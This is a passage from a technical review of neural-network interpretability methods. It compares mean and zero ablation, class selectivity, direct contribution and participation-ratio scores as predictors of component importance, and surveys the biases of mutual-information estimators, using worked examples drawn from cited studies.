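The one exact link between these statistics and ablation is that mean-ablating a unit changes nothing if its activation is the same on every input, because its mean equals that activation. Zero-ablating such a unit may still change a great deal.

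So a unit needs some variance to matter under mean ablation. Variance alone isn't enough, because the variation also has to reach the output, and the gradient g estimates how much of it does. To first order, mean ablation changes the output measure on one input by (ā − a)·g. If g is the same on every input, then

average squared effect = g² × variance

Suppose the gradients are 3 for A, 0.1 for B and 1 for C, and the output measure is linear:

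| Unit | Variance | Gradient | Mean ablation: root-mean-square effect | Zero ablation: average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

B varies the most, but C matters most under mean ablation and A under zero ablation. To get this kind of score, an analyst has to square the effects or take their absolute values before averaging. With a constant gradient, the signed effects add up to exactly zero because activations above the average cancel those below it. If the gradient varies between inputs, the average signed effect is, to first order, minus the covariance of a and g.

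The exact link holds only if the average comes from the inputs used for the ablation. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on every prompt of a task but averages 2 on ordinary text. Its variance on the task is zero, yet replacing its activation with the ordinary-text average changes it by 3 on every prompt.

The *massive activations* in large language models are an extreme example of important constants. They are a few entries of the residual stream, often at the first token, that can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical entry and nearly the same for any text. Ranking by size puts them at the top, which agrees with zero ablation, since setting them to zero can ruin the model's predictions. It disagrees with mean ablation, because replacing them with their averages does little harm, which suggests that later layers use them as a fixed offset.

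Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A plausible reason is that many ReLU units are usually off, like unit B. Setting B to its average of 1 changes its activation on every input, while setting it to zero changes only the one input in ten on which it is active.

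### Class selectivity and ablation damage

Of all these statistics, researchers have tested class selectivity most thoroughly. Morcos and colleagues used an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on boats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. It ignores the size of the response, so a unit that averages 0.001 on boats and 0 on everything else scores 1. Morcos and colleagues point out that it also gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class.

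Each unit was set to zero in turn, and the resulting increase in test loss was compared with the unit's selectivity. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, so the more selective units in the CIFAR-10 network tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, selective units were no more important than the others.

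In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity increased with depth while ablation did more damage in the early layers, so pooling all the layers would give a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the later layers showed no relationship, and most of the negative correlation came from the early ones. Any statistic tested across a whole network needs the same check, because many statistics change with depth.

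The output measure also puts selective units at a disadvantage. A unit with a selectivity of exactly 1 is active on only one class, so setting it to zero can't affect the others. If the test set has N equally common classes, overall accuracy can fall by at most 1/N, even if the unit is essential for recognizing its class. That limit is 10 percentage points for ten classes and 0.1 points for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

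We should therefore expect selectivity to predict damage to particular classes better than overall damage, and there is some evidence that it does. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe a comparison of each unit's selectivity with the largest drop in accuracy that ablating it caused for any one class. They report a correlation of about −0.22, which is still weak and is apparently negative because a drop counts as a negative change. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for every class.

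Barrett and colleagues name the summed absolute weights of a filter as one of the best known predictors of its importance. Morcos and colleagues had used this to test selectivity indirectly, reasoning that if selectivity also predicted importance, it should correlate with the summed weights. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. This reasoning holds only when both predictors are strong, because two quantities can each have a Pearson correlation of 0.6 with a third while their correlation with each other is as low as −0.28. The direct comparison of selectivity with ablation is much better evidence. The link between weight size and importance is also open to question, since *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) notes that pruning methods usually assume it.

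### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a property that many units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing the selectivity of a whole network during training. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

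With ordinary training, ResNet18, an image network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12, but accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

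The penalty might lower the selectivity of single units only by spreading it over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty had not just spread the selectivity out.

This is strong evidence that image networks don't need selective units, but a ranking depends on whether the selective units in an ordinary network matter to that network. A network that has learned to work without selective units may have developed other units to do the same job. An ordinary network had no need to do this, so it might fail if its selective units were removed.

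Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tested ordinary networks more directly. They trained ResNet-50, whose layers form four successive modules, on ImageNet. Within each module, they set channels (the filters' outputs) to zero in order from most to least class-selective, and compared the damage with that from zeroing channels in random order. In the first three modules, removing selective channels did less damage than removing random ones throughout training, but in the last module it did more. This makes sense because the last module has to supply the class information for the final decision.

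Selectivity was worse than random choice at finding important channels in most of this network. The 0.1-point limit may be part of the reason, since a highly selective channel can affect only a few of the 1,000 classes. Ranadive and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether the selective channels were important for their preferred classes.

Ranadive and colleagues also found that selective channels were more important early in training than later, most clearly in the first and third modules. Average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules. Penalizing selectivity from the start significantly reduced the network's accuracy, but penalizing it only from epoch 5 made little difference. They suggest that the early network is nearly linear and that its layers all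 learn crude class detectors together. The selective units in a finished network would then mostly be left over from this early stage. Selectivity may therefore not mean the same thing in copies of a network saved at different points in training.

### Selective groups and matching outputs

Studies disagree about whether selective units are more important. Leavitt and Morcos review earlier work in which ablating selective units lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy barely changed. The affected class wasn't always the one the unit preferred. Other studies in their review found that units selective for edge orientation or linguistic features were more important than units that were less selective.

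Later experiments have had more success by removing a group of selective units and measuring the ability that should depend on them. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) suppressed the 10% of units in a vision encoder that were most selective for faces. Face recognition got worse, and the study concludes that the effect was specific to faces, so selectivity had identified units that were both important and specialized. In the reverse experiment, the model reported a face for nearly all images once the experimenters pushed 15% of the face-selective units in the "face" direction.

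*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) ran a similar test on a transformer trained on recordings from neurons, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Ablating the features tuned to gratings at 0° made that orientation harder to decode and had little effect on others. Ablating the features associated with one type of cell lowered decoding accuracy for that type from 0.73 to 0.56. This is weaker evidence of causal importance, because the test measured decoding, and removing features chosen for carrying certain information should make that information harder to decode.

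Single units can seem unimportant even when they track something the network uses. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found a unit that distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words, but ablating its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The study attributes this to redundancy, since ablating a block of units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. It recommends removing the direction in activation space that represents the distinction, which removes the information from all the units that carry it. This tests whether the network uses the distinction, even if ablating any one of those units has little effect.

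### Heads that match biology

Selectivity measures how well a unit's activity matches a label. Researchers have also scored attention heads by how well they match something in the outside world, but two recent studies found that these scores poorly predicted which heads were important.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. It ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention between genes recovered known cases of one gene regulating another. It then set groups of heads to zero and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when experimenters suppress a particular gene. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a gene that responded scores higher than one that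 didn't, where 0.5 is chance.

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 by known regulation | 0.704 |
| Top 20 by known regulation | 0.703 |
| Top 50 by known regulation | 0.701 |
| Bottom 5 by known regulation | 0.706 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Removing the top 50 heads had no statistically significant effect. Removing 20 random heads clearly did, but it lowered AUROC by only 0.007, about 3% of the model's margin over chance.

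The comparison with random heads is useful because it shows that the measure could fall. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task before any ablation, so its score couldn't fall and no head could appear important for the task.

Kendiukhov's result has another possible explanation. The score with no heads removed, 0.704, is also the score the study got from attention in layer 13, its main layer. If the ablation tests also measured attention in that layer, changes to later layers could not have affected the score. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, gave exactly 0.704. The attention that best matched known regulation was concentrated in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have been too late in the network to affect the score. A random sample would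 usually include more early heads.

Kendiukhov reports that removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's own output scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. The ranking picked out heads with unusually large effects on output scores, though it failed to predict the effect on another measure.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked attention heads by how closely their activity aligned with human brain activity. Within a model, the better-aligned heads did not have larger effects under activation patching. The study also removed heads cumulatively, from highest to lowest score, under three rankings. Removing the most brain-aligned heads first did the least damage of the three in all 17 models, but over the first 30% of heads removed, it still did more damage than a random order in 15 of them. Brain alignment therefore predicted damage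 better than chance in this test, but much worse than patching effects did.

### Direct contribution to the output

A component's direct contribution has a closer connection to the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, and the output score is a weighted sum of the stream's entries once we set aside the final rescaling, the score splits exactly into one part per component:

direct contribution = w · c

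where c is what the component adds to the stream and w is the direction that the output layer reads. For the logit difference, w is the difference between the output weights for the right and wrong answers.

This is gradient times activation without the indirect routes. An early head that affects the answer only by supplying information to a later head can have a direct contribution of zero, however important it is. A component in the last layer with only the final rescaling after it has almost no indirect contribution.

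*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared direct contributions with patching in two *reward models*, which are language models trained to score answers. Developers use the scores to train chatbots. The test used one preferred and one dispreferred answer for each of three qualities. Nadaf patched each of the 64 attention and MLP layers by replacing its activations on the preferred answer with those from the dispreferred one. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the size of a layer's direct contribution and the size of its patching effect.

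| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the three layers with the largest direct contributions were the last three MLPs (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), while the three with the largest patching effects were the first two MLPs and the first attention layer (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09). For every quality and model Nadaf examined, the last MLP was among the top ten by direct contribution for at least 192 of 200 pairs, so the ranking by direct contribution hardly depended on the answers.

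No layer comes after the last MLP to compensate for patching it, so its small patching effect can't be due to compensation by parallel routes, which is how Nadaf explains the small effects of the late MLPs. Apart from the final rescaling, patching the last MLP should change the score by the difference between its direct contributions on the two answers. If it contributes 5.6 on one answer and 5.5 on the other, patching it changes the score by only 0.1. Rankings by total contribution and by patching effect will then disagree for the same reason that zero ablation and patching disagree. The difference in direct contribution is a better comparison for patching than the total.

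The large effects of the early layers are also suspicious. Two answers to a question usually have different words in different places, so replacing the first MLP's activations at every position could scramble the text passed to later layers. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between the helpfulness scores of preferred and dispreferred answers. A patch that only transferred the qualities of the worse answer should not normally exceed that gap by so much. With three pairs per model, these correlations are weak evidence about how well direct contribution works in general. But direct contribution omits indirect effects, which is a good reason not to use it to rank early layers.

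Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tried to improve on direct contribution in a classifier that detects prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text given to a language model. Their *influence score* multiplies three quantities:

influence = direct contribution × head's share of its layer's output × layer's share of the total

They ablated the six heads with the highest influence scores and counted the changes on 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. When they chose the heads using correctly detected attacks, ablation lost 257 detections, compared with 161 for six heads chosen by direct contribution alone and 117 for six chosen by their share of the output. When they chose the heads using correctly accepted harmless prompts, ablating those with the highest influence scores had little effect on that group, losing 9 correct acceptances out of about 20,000 harmless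 prompts. Ablating heads chosen by direct contribution lowered the overall F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for the influence score.

Bouger and colleagues conclude that their score finds components with a causal role. The evidence for this is thin because none of the three methods chose heads at random, and ablating six random heads might also have reduced detections by a hundred. The extra terms in the score may also count size twice, because a head that writes more to the residual stream already tends to have a larger direct contribution.

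### Statistics that found important heads and neurons

Xu had more success with a statistic that measures how many different directions a head's output takes. Collect the output of one head on N inputs, at the position where the model has to answer, and put the N lists of numbers into a matrix. Its singular values σᵢ give the strength of the output along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The score, which Xu calls the *participation ratio*, is

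PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

PR is 1 if the output always points in the same direction, and 4 if its strength is equally divided among four directions. With 90% of the squared strength in one direction and 10% in another, PR is about 1.4. Multiplying all the outputs by 1,000 doesn't change PR, so it measures how varied a head's output is but not how large.

Xu computed PR at many points during training and summed its excess over 1, weighting each interval by the increase in the logarithm of the number of training tokens. The sum favors heads whose output stays varied. Some first-layer heads in the Pythia models began with a PR of about 60 only because their attention was still random, and fell to between 2 and 30 by the end of training. Ranking heads by how much PR changed would instead have put these heads near the top.

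The main test used a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads that had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. The score picked out four heads in the first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while ablating four other heads in the same layer, or ten random heads from later layers, had no effect. The same-layer control makes the result convincing because it rules out the possibility that ablating any four first-layer heads would lower accuracy this much. Xu trained the model six times from different random starting points, and although each copy used different heads, the score found them without any labels.

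The score was less specific in models of about a billion parameters, where most of the highest-ranked heads were general-purpose heads in the first two layers, ahead of the heads that performed the task. Xu therefore also checks where each head attends, for example whether it has the attention pattern of an induction head. The method also needs saved copies of the model from throughout training, which many developers don't release.

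*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) selected neurons whose activations resembled those of neurons in other copies of the model, trained from different random starting points. Ablating these "universal" neurons raised the prediction loss much more than ablating the others, at every stage of training that the study examined. The first layer was the most sensitive. A neuron that several networks develop independently is probably useful for prediction in general, but its universality doesn't show which task it serves.

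An analyst may not need any of these statistics for attention heads. If a model has a few hundred heads, ablating each one takes only a few hundred forward passes per batch. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to decide which heads to delete. It masks one head at a time, measures the increase in prediction loss on three or five separate subsets of the data, and takes the median so that one unusual subset can't determine the ranking. Activation statistics save much more work on individual neurons, which can number in the millions.

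## Estimating mutual information from activations

Mutual information depends on probabilities, which an analyst must estimate from a limited number of inputs. The resulting errors can be larger than the differences in mutual information between the components being ranked.

### Choosing the two variables

For ranking components, the most useful mutual information is usually that between a unit's activation and a label. It can't exceed the label's entropy, so it is at most 1 bit for a balanced binary label and 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes. Estimating it by counting how often each activation occurs with each label fails when all the recorded activations differ, as they usually do. Each value then occurs once and determines its example's label, so every unit gets the maximum score, even one whose activations are random. A simple way to avoid this is to record only whether a neuron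 is active, as Amjad and colleagues did.

Mutual information is also commonly estimated between the activations of two units. It measures how much information the activations share, which may reveal redundancy. It is infinite if the activations are continuous and one is an exact copy of the other.

The information that a layer T carries about the network's input X is harder to interpret. A deterministic network always produces the same activations from the same input. If a dataset contains n equally likely inputs and each produces a different set of activations, the layer identifies the input exactly, so

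I(X;T) = log n

whatever the weights are. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that this holds for almost any weights if the activation function always increases, as tanh does (tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1). ReLU can lose information because it turns all negative numbers into zero.

If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information between them and a layer's activations is typically infinite. A random number between 0 and 1 carries k bits when written to k binary digits, and writing it exactly takes infinitely many. A layer can therefore hold unlimited information about its input in tiny differences between activations, even if no later layer could use them.

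### The information bottleneck dispute

The *information bottleneck* theory proposes that a good layer keeps information about the label and discards the rest of the input. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested this on small tanh networks with 4,096 equally likely inputs and a binary label. They divided each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. Averaged over 50 random starting points, the layers' information about the label rose early in training, and their information about the input then fell during a much longer phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this phase compression and credited it with largely preventing overfitting.

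The true information about the input could hardly have fallen, because for such a network it stays at ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats. What fell was the entropy of the binned activations, which depends on the width of the bins. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron activations of 0.13, 0.16, 0.83 and 0.97 early in training, and 0.12, 0.14, 0.93 and 0.96 later. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins gives these entropies:

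| Bins | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 100 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Only the analyst who used ten bins would report compression.

Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU instead of tanh, using 100 bins, and saw no compression. They argued that the effect came from tanh activations piling up near −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression, but another group reported both phases in a ReLU network.

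In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) reran both experiments with different numbers of bins. They also trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values (8 bits). The networks themselves compute with these rounded values, so their mutual information can be calculated exactly.

| Network | Method | Compression in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 30 bins | In every layer |
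| tanh | 100 or 256 bins | In the layers whose curves could be told apart |
| ReLU | 30 bins | Unreliable estimates |
| ReLU | 100 bins | None |
| tanh, 8-bit | Exact | In the last hidden layer |
| ReLU, 8-bit | Exact | None |

With 30 bins, the estimated mutual information with the label was higher in some later layers of the ReLU network than in earlier ones. The true values can't behave this way, because a later layer gets all its information from the earlier ones. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original tanh results were not artifacts of binning, since the exact calculation also showed compression. But it showed compression in only one hidden layer, so binning produced much of what the original plots showed.

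The estimate depends on the range of the bins as well as their number. For ReLU networks, Saxe and colleagues set the top of the range to the largest activation seen anywhere in the network during training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the largest activations can differ a hundredfold between layers and stages of training, so all of a layer's activations may land in the lowest bin. They chose bins that each held the same number of distinct activation values. With these bins, whether a ReLU network showed compression depended on its random starting weights.

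In the most convincing explanation, from Goldfeld and colleagues, binned entropy measures how clustered the activations are at a chosen resolution. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class often move closer together and begin to share bins, so the entropy falls. The measure is less useful for large layers, because inputs that share a bin for one neuron usually fall in different bins for another. In a network trained on handwritten digits, even two bins per neuron gave almost every one of 10,000 images its own combination, so the layer's entropy stayed near ln 10,000, although the entropies of most individual units in one layer fell during training.

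### The bias of binning

To estimate the mutual information between one unit and a label, an analyst can sort the unit's activations into bins, count how often each bin occurs with each label, and use the resulting fractions as the probabilities in the mutual information formula. The result is called the *plug-in* estimate. It tends to be too high because it treats chance differences in the counts as information.

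Suppose a unit's activation is independent of ten equally common classes, and the analyst uses 30 equally full bins and 1,000 samples. The true information is zero. But there are 300 combinations of bin and class, with an average of only 3.3 samples in each, so the counts are uneven. When every combination is possible, the average estimate for independent variables is approximately

(bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

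where N is the number of samples. Here that is 29 × 9 / (2,000 × 0.693), or about 0.19 bits. The standard deviation between such units is only about 0.016 bits, so the result would look consistent if the analyst repeated it on new data. Recording only whether the unit is active reduces the bias to about 0.006 bits, but loses any information in the size of the activation.

This bias can change a ranking. If one irrelevant unit's activations spread over 30 bins and another's over only five, their average scores are about 0.19 and 0.03 bits, and the first ranks higher only because its activations occupy more bins. Choosing each unit's bins to hold equal numbers of samples reduces this problem, though a ReLU neuron that is off on most inputs will still have most of its samples in one bin.

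### Nearest neighbors and the Gaussian formula

Nearest-neighbor methods avoid fixed bins. The best known is that of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, published in 2004. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest sample when both variables count. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance on each variable separately, nₓ and n_y. The estimate is

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)] nats

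where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 1,000 samples and k = 3, counts of about 50 on each variable give an estimate near 0. Counts of 10 give 3.1 nats, because samples that are close on one variable are then much more likely to be close on the other.

The method works well for a few continuous variables but tends to underestimate strong relationships. Each count is at least k − 1, so in this example the estimate can't exceed 5.98 nats. The method also assumes no exact ties, but a ReLU neuron that is off on half the inputs outputs zero for all of that half.

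If both variables are normally distributed and related linearly, their correlation ρ is enough to calculate the information:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits, and 0.9 gives 1.20 bits. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) omits the minus sign from this formula, which would make the information negative. This is evidently a misprint, since the paper's general formula for several variables gives the right sign.

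The Gaussian formula needs few samples. For two independent normal variables and 1,000 samples, its average error is less than 0.001 bits. But it can underestimate or overestimate mutual information when the variables aren't jointly Gaussian. If a is normally distributed around zero, its correlation with a² is zero, so the formula gives zero even though a determines a² exactly. If a binary activation matches a balanced binary label 90% of the time, the correlation is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.74 bits, but the true value is 0.53.

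### Bounds from classifiers

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict the label from the activations, then calculate how much information it must have had to reach its accuracy. If the error rate is e and there are K classes, *Fano's inequality* gives

I ≥ H(label) − H_b(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For a balanced binary label the last term is zero. A classifier with 90% accuracy therefore guarantees at least 1 − 0.469, or 0.53 bits. For ten equally common classes, the same accuracy guarantees 2.54 bits.

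The true information may be higher than this bound. Suppose the activation fully reveals a balanced binary label on 80% of inputs and carries no information about it on the rest. The best classifier has an accuracy of 90%, but the activation carries 0.8 bits. A weak classifier lowers the bound further. Venkatesh and colleagues found that a linear classifier did very poorly on synthetic data with a nonlinear relationship, so they used a nonlinear one for that data.

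The guarantee also requires the correct label entropy and accuracy. If 90% of the labels are 0, always guessing 0 gives 90% accuracy, but the label's entropy is only 0.469 bits, so the bound is zero. The accuracy must be measured on examples that the classifier didn't train on, and this measurement has sampling error. With 100 balanced test examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. At 84%, which is two standard errors lower, the bound is only 0.37 bits.

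Venkatesh and colleagues used these bounds to estimate how much information one neuron adds to others, by subtracting the bound for the others from the bound for the whole group. The difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high. For example, if the true information is 0.6 bits both with and without the extra neuron, and the classifiers give bounds of 0.5 bits with it and 0.4 without it, the estimate is 0.1 bits even though the neuron adds none. Venkatesh and colleagues also replaced negative differences with zero, which removes negative errors that would have offset positive ones and makes the average estimate too high.

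### Adding noise or compressing the activations

Goldfeld and colleagues make the mutual information between a layer and its input meaningful by adding random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. The mutual information then reflects how well the inputs can be told apart despite the noise. If two equally likely inputs give activations 0.1 apart, the mutual information is nearly 1 bit when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but only about 0.002 bits when the standard deviation is 1.

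The result depends on the noise level, much as a binned estimate depends on the bin width. But the network actually runs with this noise, so the information is a property of the noisy network. It is a reasonable guide to a network without noise only if the noise hardly changes the network's behavior. In a network that classified handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the average number of validation errors from 50 to 51, but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200.

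Even with the noise, the estimate needs large samples. For one small network, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated from their theorem that they needed 4 billion samples to keep the error to about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million after checking that adding more didn't change the result. In the worst case, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer.

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) reduce the number of dimensions before estimating mutual information. They tested this on 5,000 pairs of synthetic images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. They generated each image from two or four underlying numbers, which let them set the true mutual information in advance. All four classical estimators they tried failed on the uncompressed images. After a neural network had compressed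 the images, a weighted nearest-neighbor method was the most accurate.

These images were well suited to compression because a few numbers described them completely, but activations may not be as well suited. Suppose a layer has two neurons. One varies between −10 and 10 independently of the label, and the other is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. Keeping only the direction with the most variance would keep the first neuron and discard the second, reducing the information about the label from 1 bit to 0. Butakov and colleagues prove that this kind of compression can lose any amount of information.

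### Neural estimators and the ln N limit

Neural estimators train a second network, the *critic*, to distinguish real pairs of x and y from pairs made by shuffling. *MINE* is based on the inequality

I ≥ average of f(x, y) over real pairs − ln(average of e^f(x, y) over shuffled pairs)

where f is the critic's output. A better critic brings the bound closer to the true information. But a few very large values can dominate the second average, and a sample may miss them. The second term is then too small and the estimate can exceed the true information.

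*InfoNCE* instead trains the critic to pick the real partner of x from K candidates. Its estimate can't exceed ln K on average, which is 4.85 nats for 128 candidates. If the true information is 10 nats, the estimate will average less than half of that, even with a perfect critic.

A better estimator can't fully solve this problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018; later published jointly with Stratos) proves that a lower bound can't exceed the order of ln N if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution.

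Suppose a component copies a variable that has 10 million equally likely values, so the information is ln 10,000,000, or 16.1 nats. In 1,000 samples, there is a 95% chance that no value appears twice. The sample would look the same if there were a trillion possible values and the information were 27.6 nats. A method that never overstates the information in the first case therefore can't give an estimate above 16.1 nats in the second. Repeats become likely once the number of samples, N, approaches the square root of the number of values, so the highest possible estimate in this example grows as 2 ln N.

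*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a similar theorem for KL divergence, with a ceiling of ln N for N samples, and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. Guaranteeing 20 nats would take about e²⁰, or 485 million, samples.

The limit hardly matters for one unit and a ten-class label, because the information can't exceed 2.3 nats, but it matters much more for two large layers. The limit applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that make no assumptions about the distribution. The Gaussian formula can give an estimate of 20 nats from 1,000 samples, but that estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the variables are Gaussian.

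### Recent comparisons in high dimensions

The accuracy of an estimate may depend less on the number of recorded values than on the number of underlying variables that determine them. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested this by embedding ten underlying variables in 500 observed ones. It gave the neural estimators an effectively unlimited supply of new data to rule out overfitting, so the tests don't show how the estimators would perform on 1,000 prompts. In one of the ten-dimensional tests, every estimator still underestimated the mutual information. *SMILE*, a variant of MINE, tended to overestimate when the mutual information was high.

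*InfoBridge* (2025) tested more difficult cases, with 20 to 160 dimensions, true mutual information of 10, 20, 40 and 80, and 100,000 training samples. MINE and InfoNCE failed to capture the high values, and the paper's own method was the most accurate. With that many samples, the ceiling for a guaranteed bound is about ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, so three of the four values were above it, whether the paper measured them in bits or nats. The new method's success on those three must depend on how well its assumptions fit the test distributions, and its performance on activations could differ.

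*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It varies the true mutual information, the number of dimensions and the shape of the individual variables' distributions, and it includes real images paired in controlled ways. It compares non-parametric methods such as nearest neighbors, variational methods such as MINE, and generative methods, which model the distributions themselves. Each kind outperformed the others in some settings, so an analyst should choose an estimator by testing it on data that resemble the activations in question.

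| Estimator | Main source of error | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Too high with few samples, too low with coarse bins | One unit and a label |
| Nearest neighbors | Too low for strong relationships; unreliable with exact ties | Two continuous units |
| Gaussian formula | Wrong in either direction if the data aren't Gaussian | Quick screening of many pairs |
| Classifier bound | Too low with a weak classifier | A group of units and a label |
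| Neural bounds | Often too low at high values, sometimes too high | Two groups of units with many samples |
| Added noise | Describes the noisy network | A small layer and its input |
| Compression | Misses any information that the compression discards | A large layer with few underlying variables |

### A ceiling in a study of attention heads

In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) measured how much information pairs of attention heads share. Bouchaffra ran language models on 500 math problems from GSM8K and recorded the position each head attended to most. In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads shared about 6.215 units of information, which Bouchaffra interprets as uniform redundancy.

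But ln 500 is also 6.215, and the study's derivation uses natural logarithms. The match is probably a ceiling effect. The method section describes the recorded output as a single position, but the experiments section describes a sequence of positions, and such a sequence is likely to be different for every problem. The plug-in entropy of each head would then be ln 500, and so would the entropy of the pair, which gives

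I = ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = ln 500

This would happen even if the heads were unrelated. We would also expect the slightly lower values, such as 6.204, if a few problems happened to produce the same sequence.

The ceiling may also explain the results for groups of three heads. Bouchaffra reports that every such group had a negative interaction score, and interprets this as further evidence of redundancy. The score is

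−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃ − H₁₂ − H₁₃ − H₂₃ + H₁₂₃)

where H₁₂ is the joint entropy of heads 1 and 2, and so on. If all seven entropies equal ln 500, the score is −6.215. If one head has a lower entropy h and the other six values are still ln 500, the score is −h, and that head's mutual information with each of the others is h. In GPT-2, one head in the first layer had a lower entropy than the others. The lowest pairwise values were about 5.4, and the score for a group that included this head was −5.403.

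These matches make the reported values poor evidence of redundancy, though they don't prove that the heads are independent. Bouchaffra doesn't report a shuffled control, which would pair one head's output on each problem with another head's output on a random problem. If the ceiling explanation is right, this control would also give 6.215, and using 1,000 problems would raise the result to about ln 1,000, or 6.908.

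### Checking an estimate

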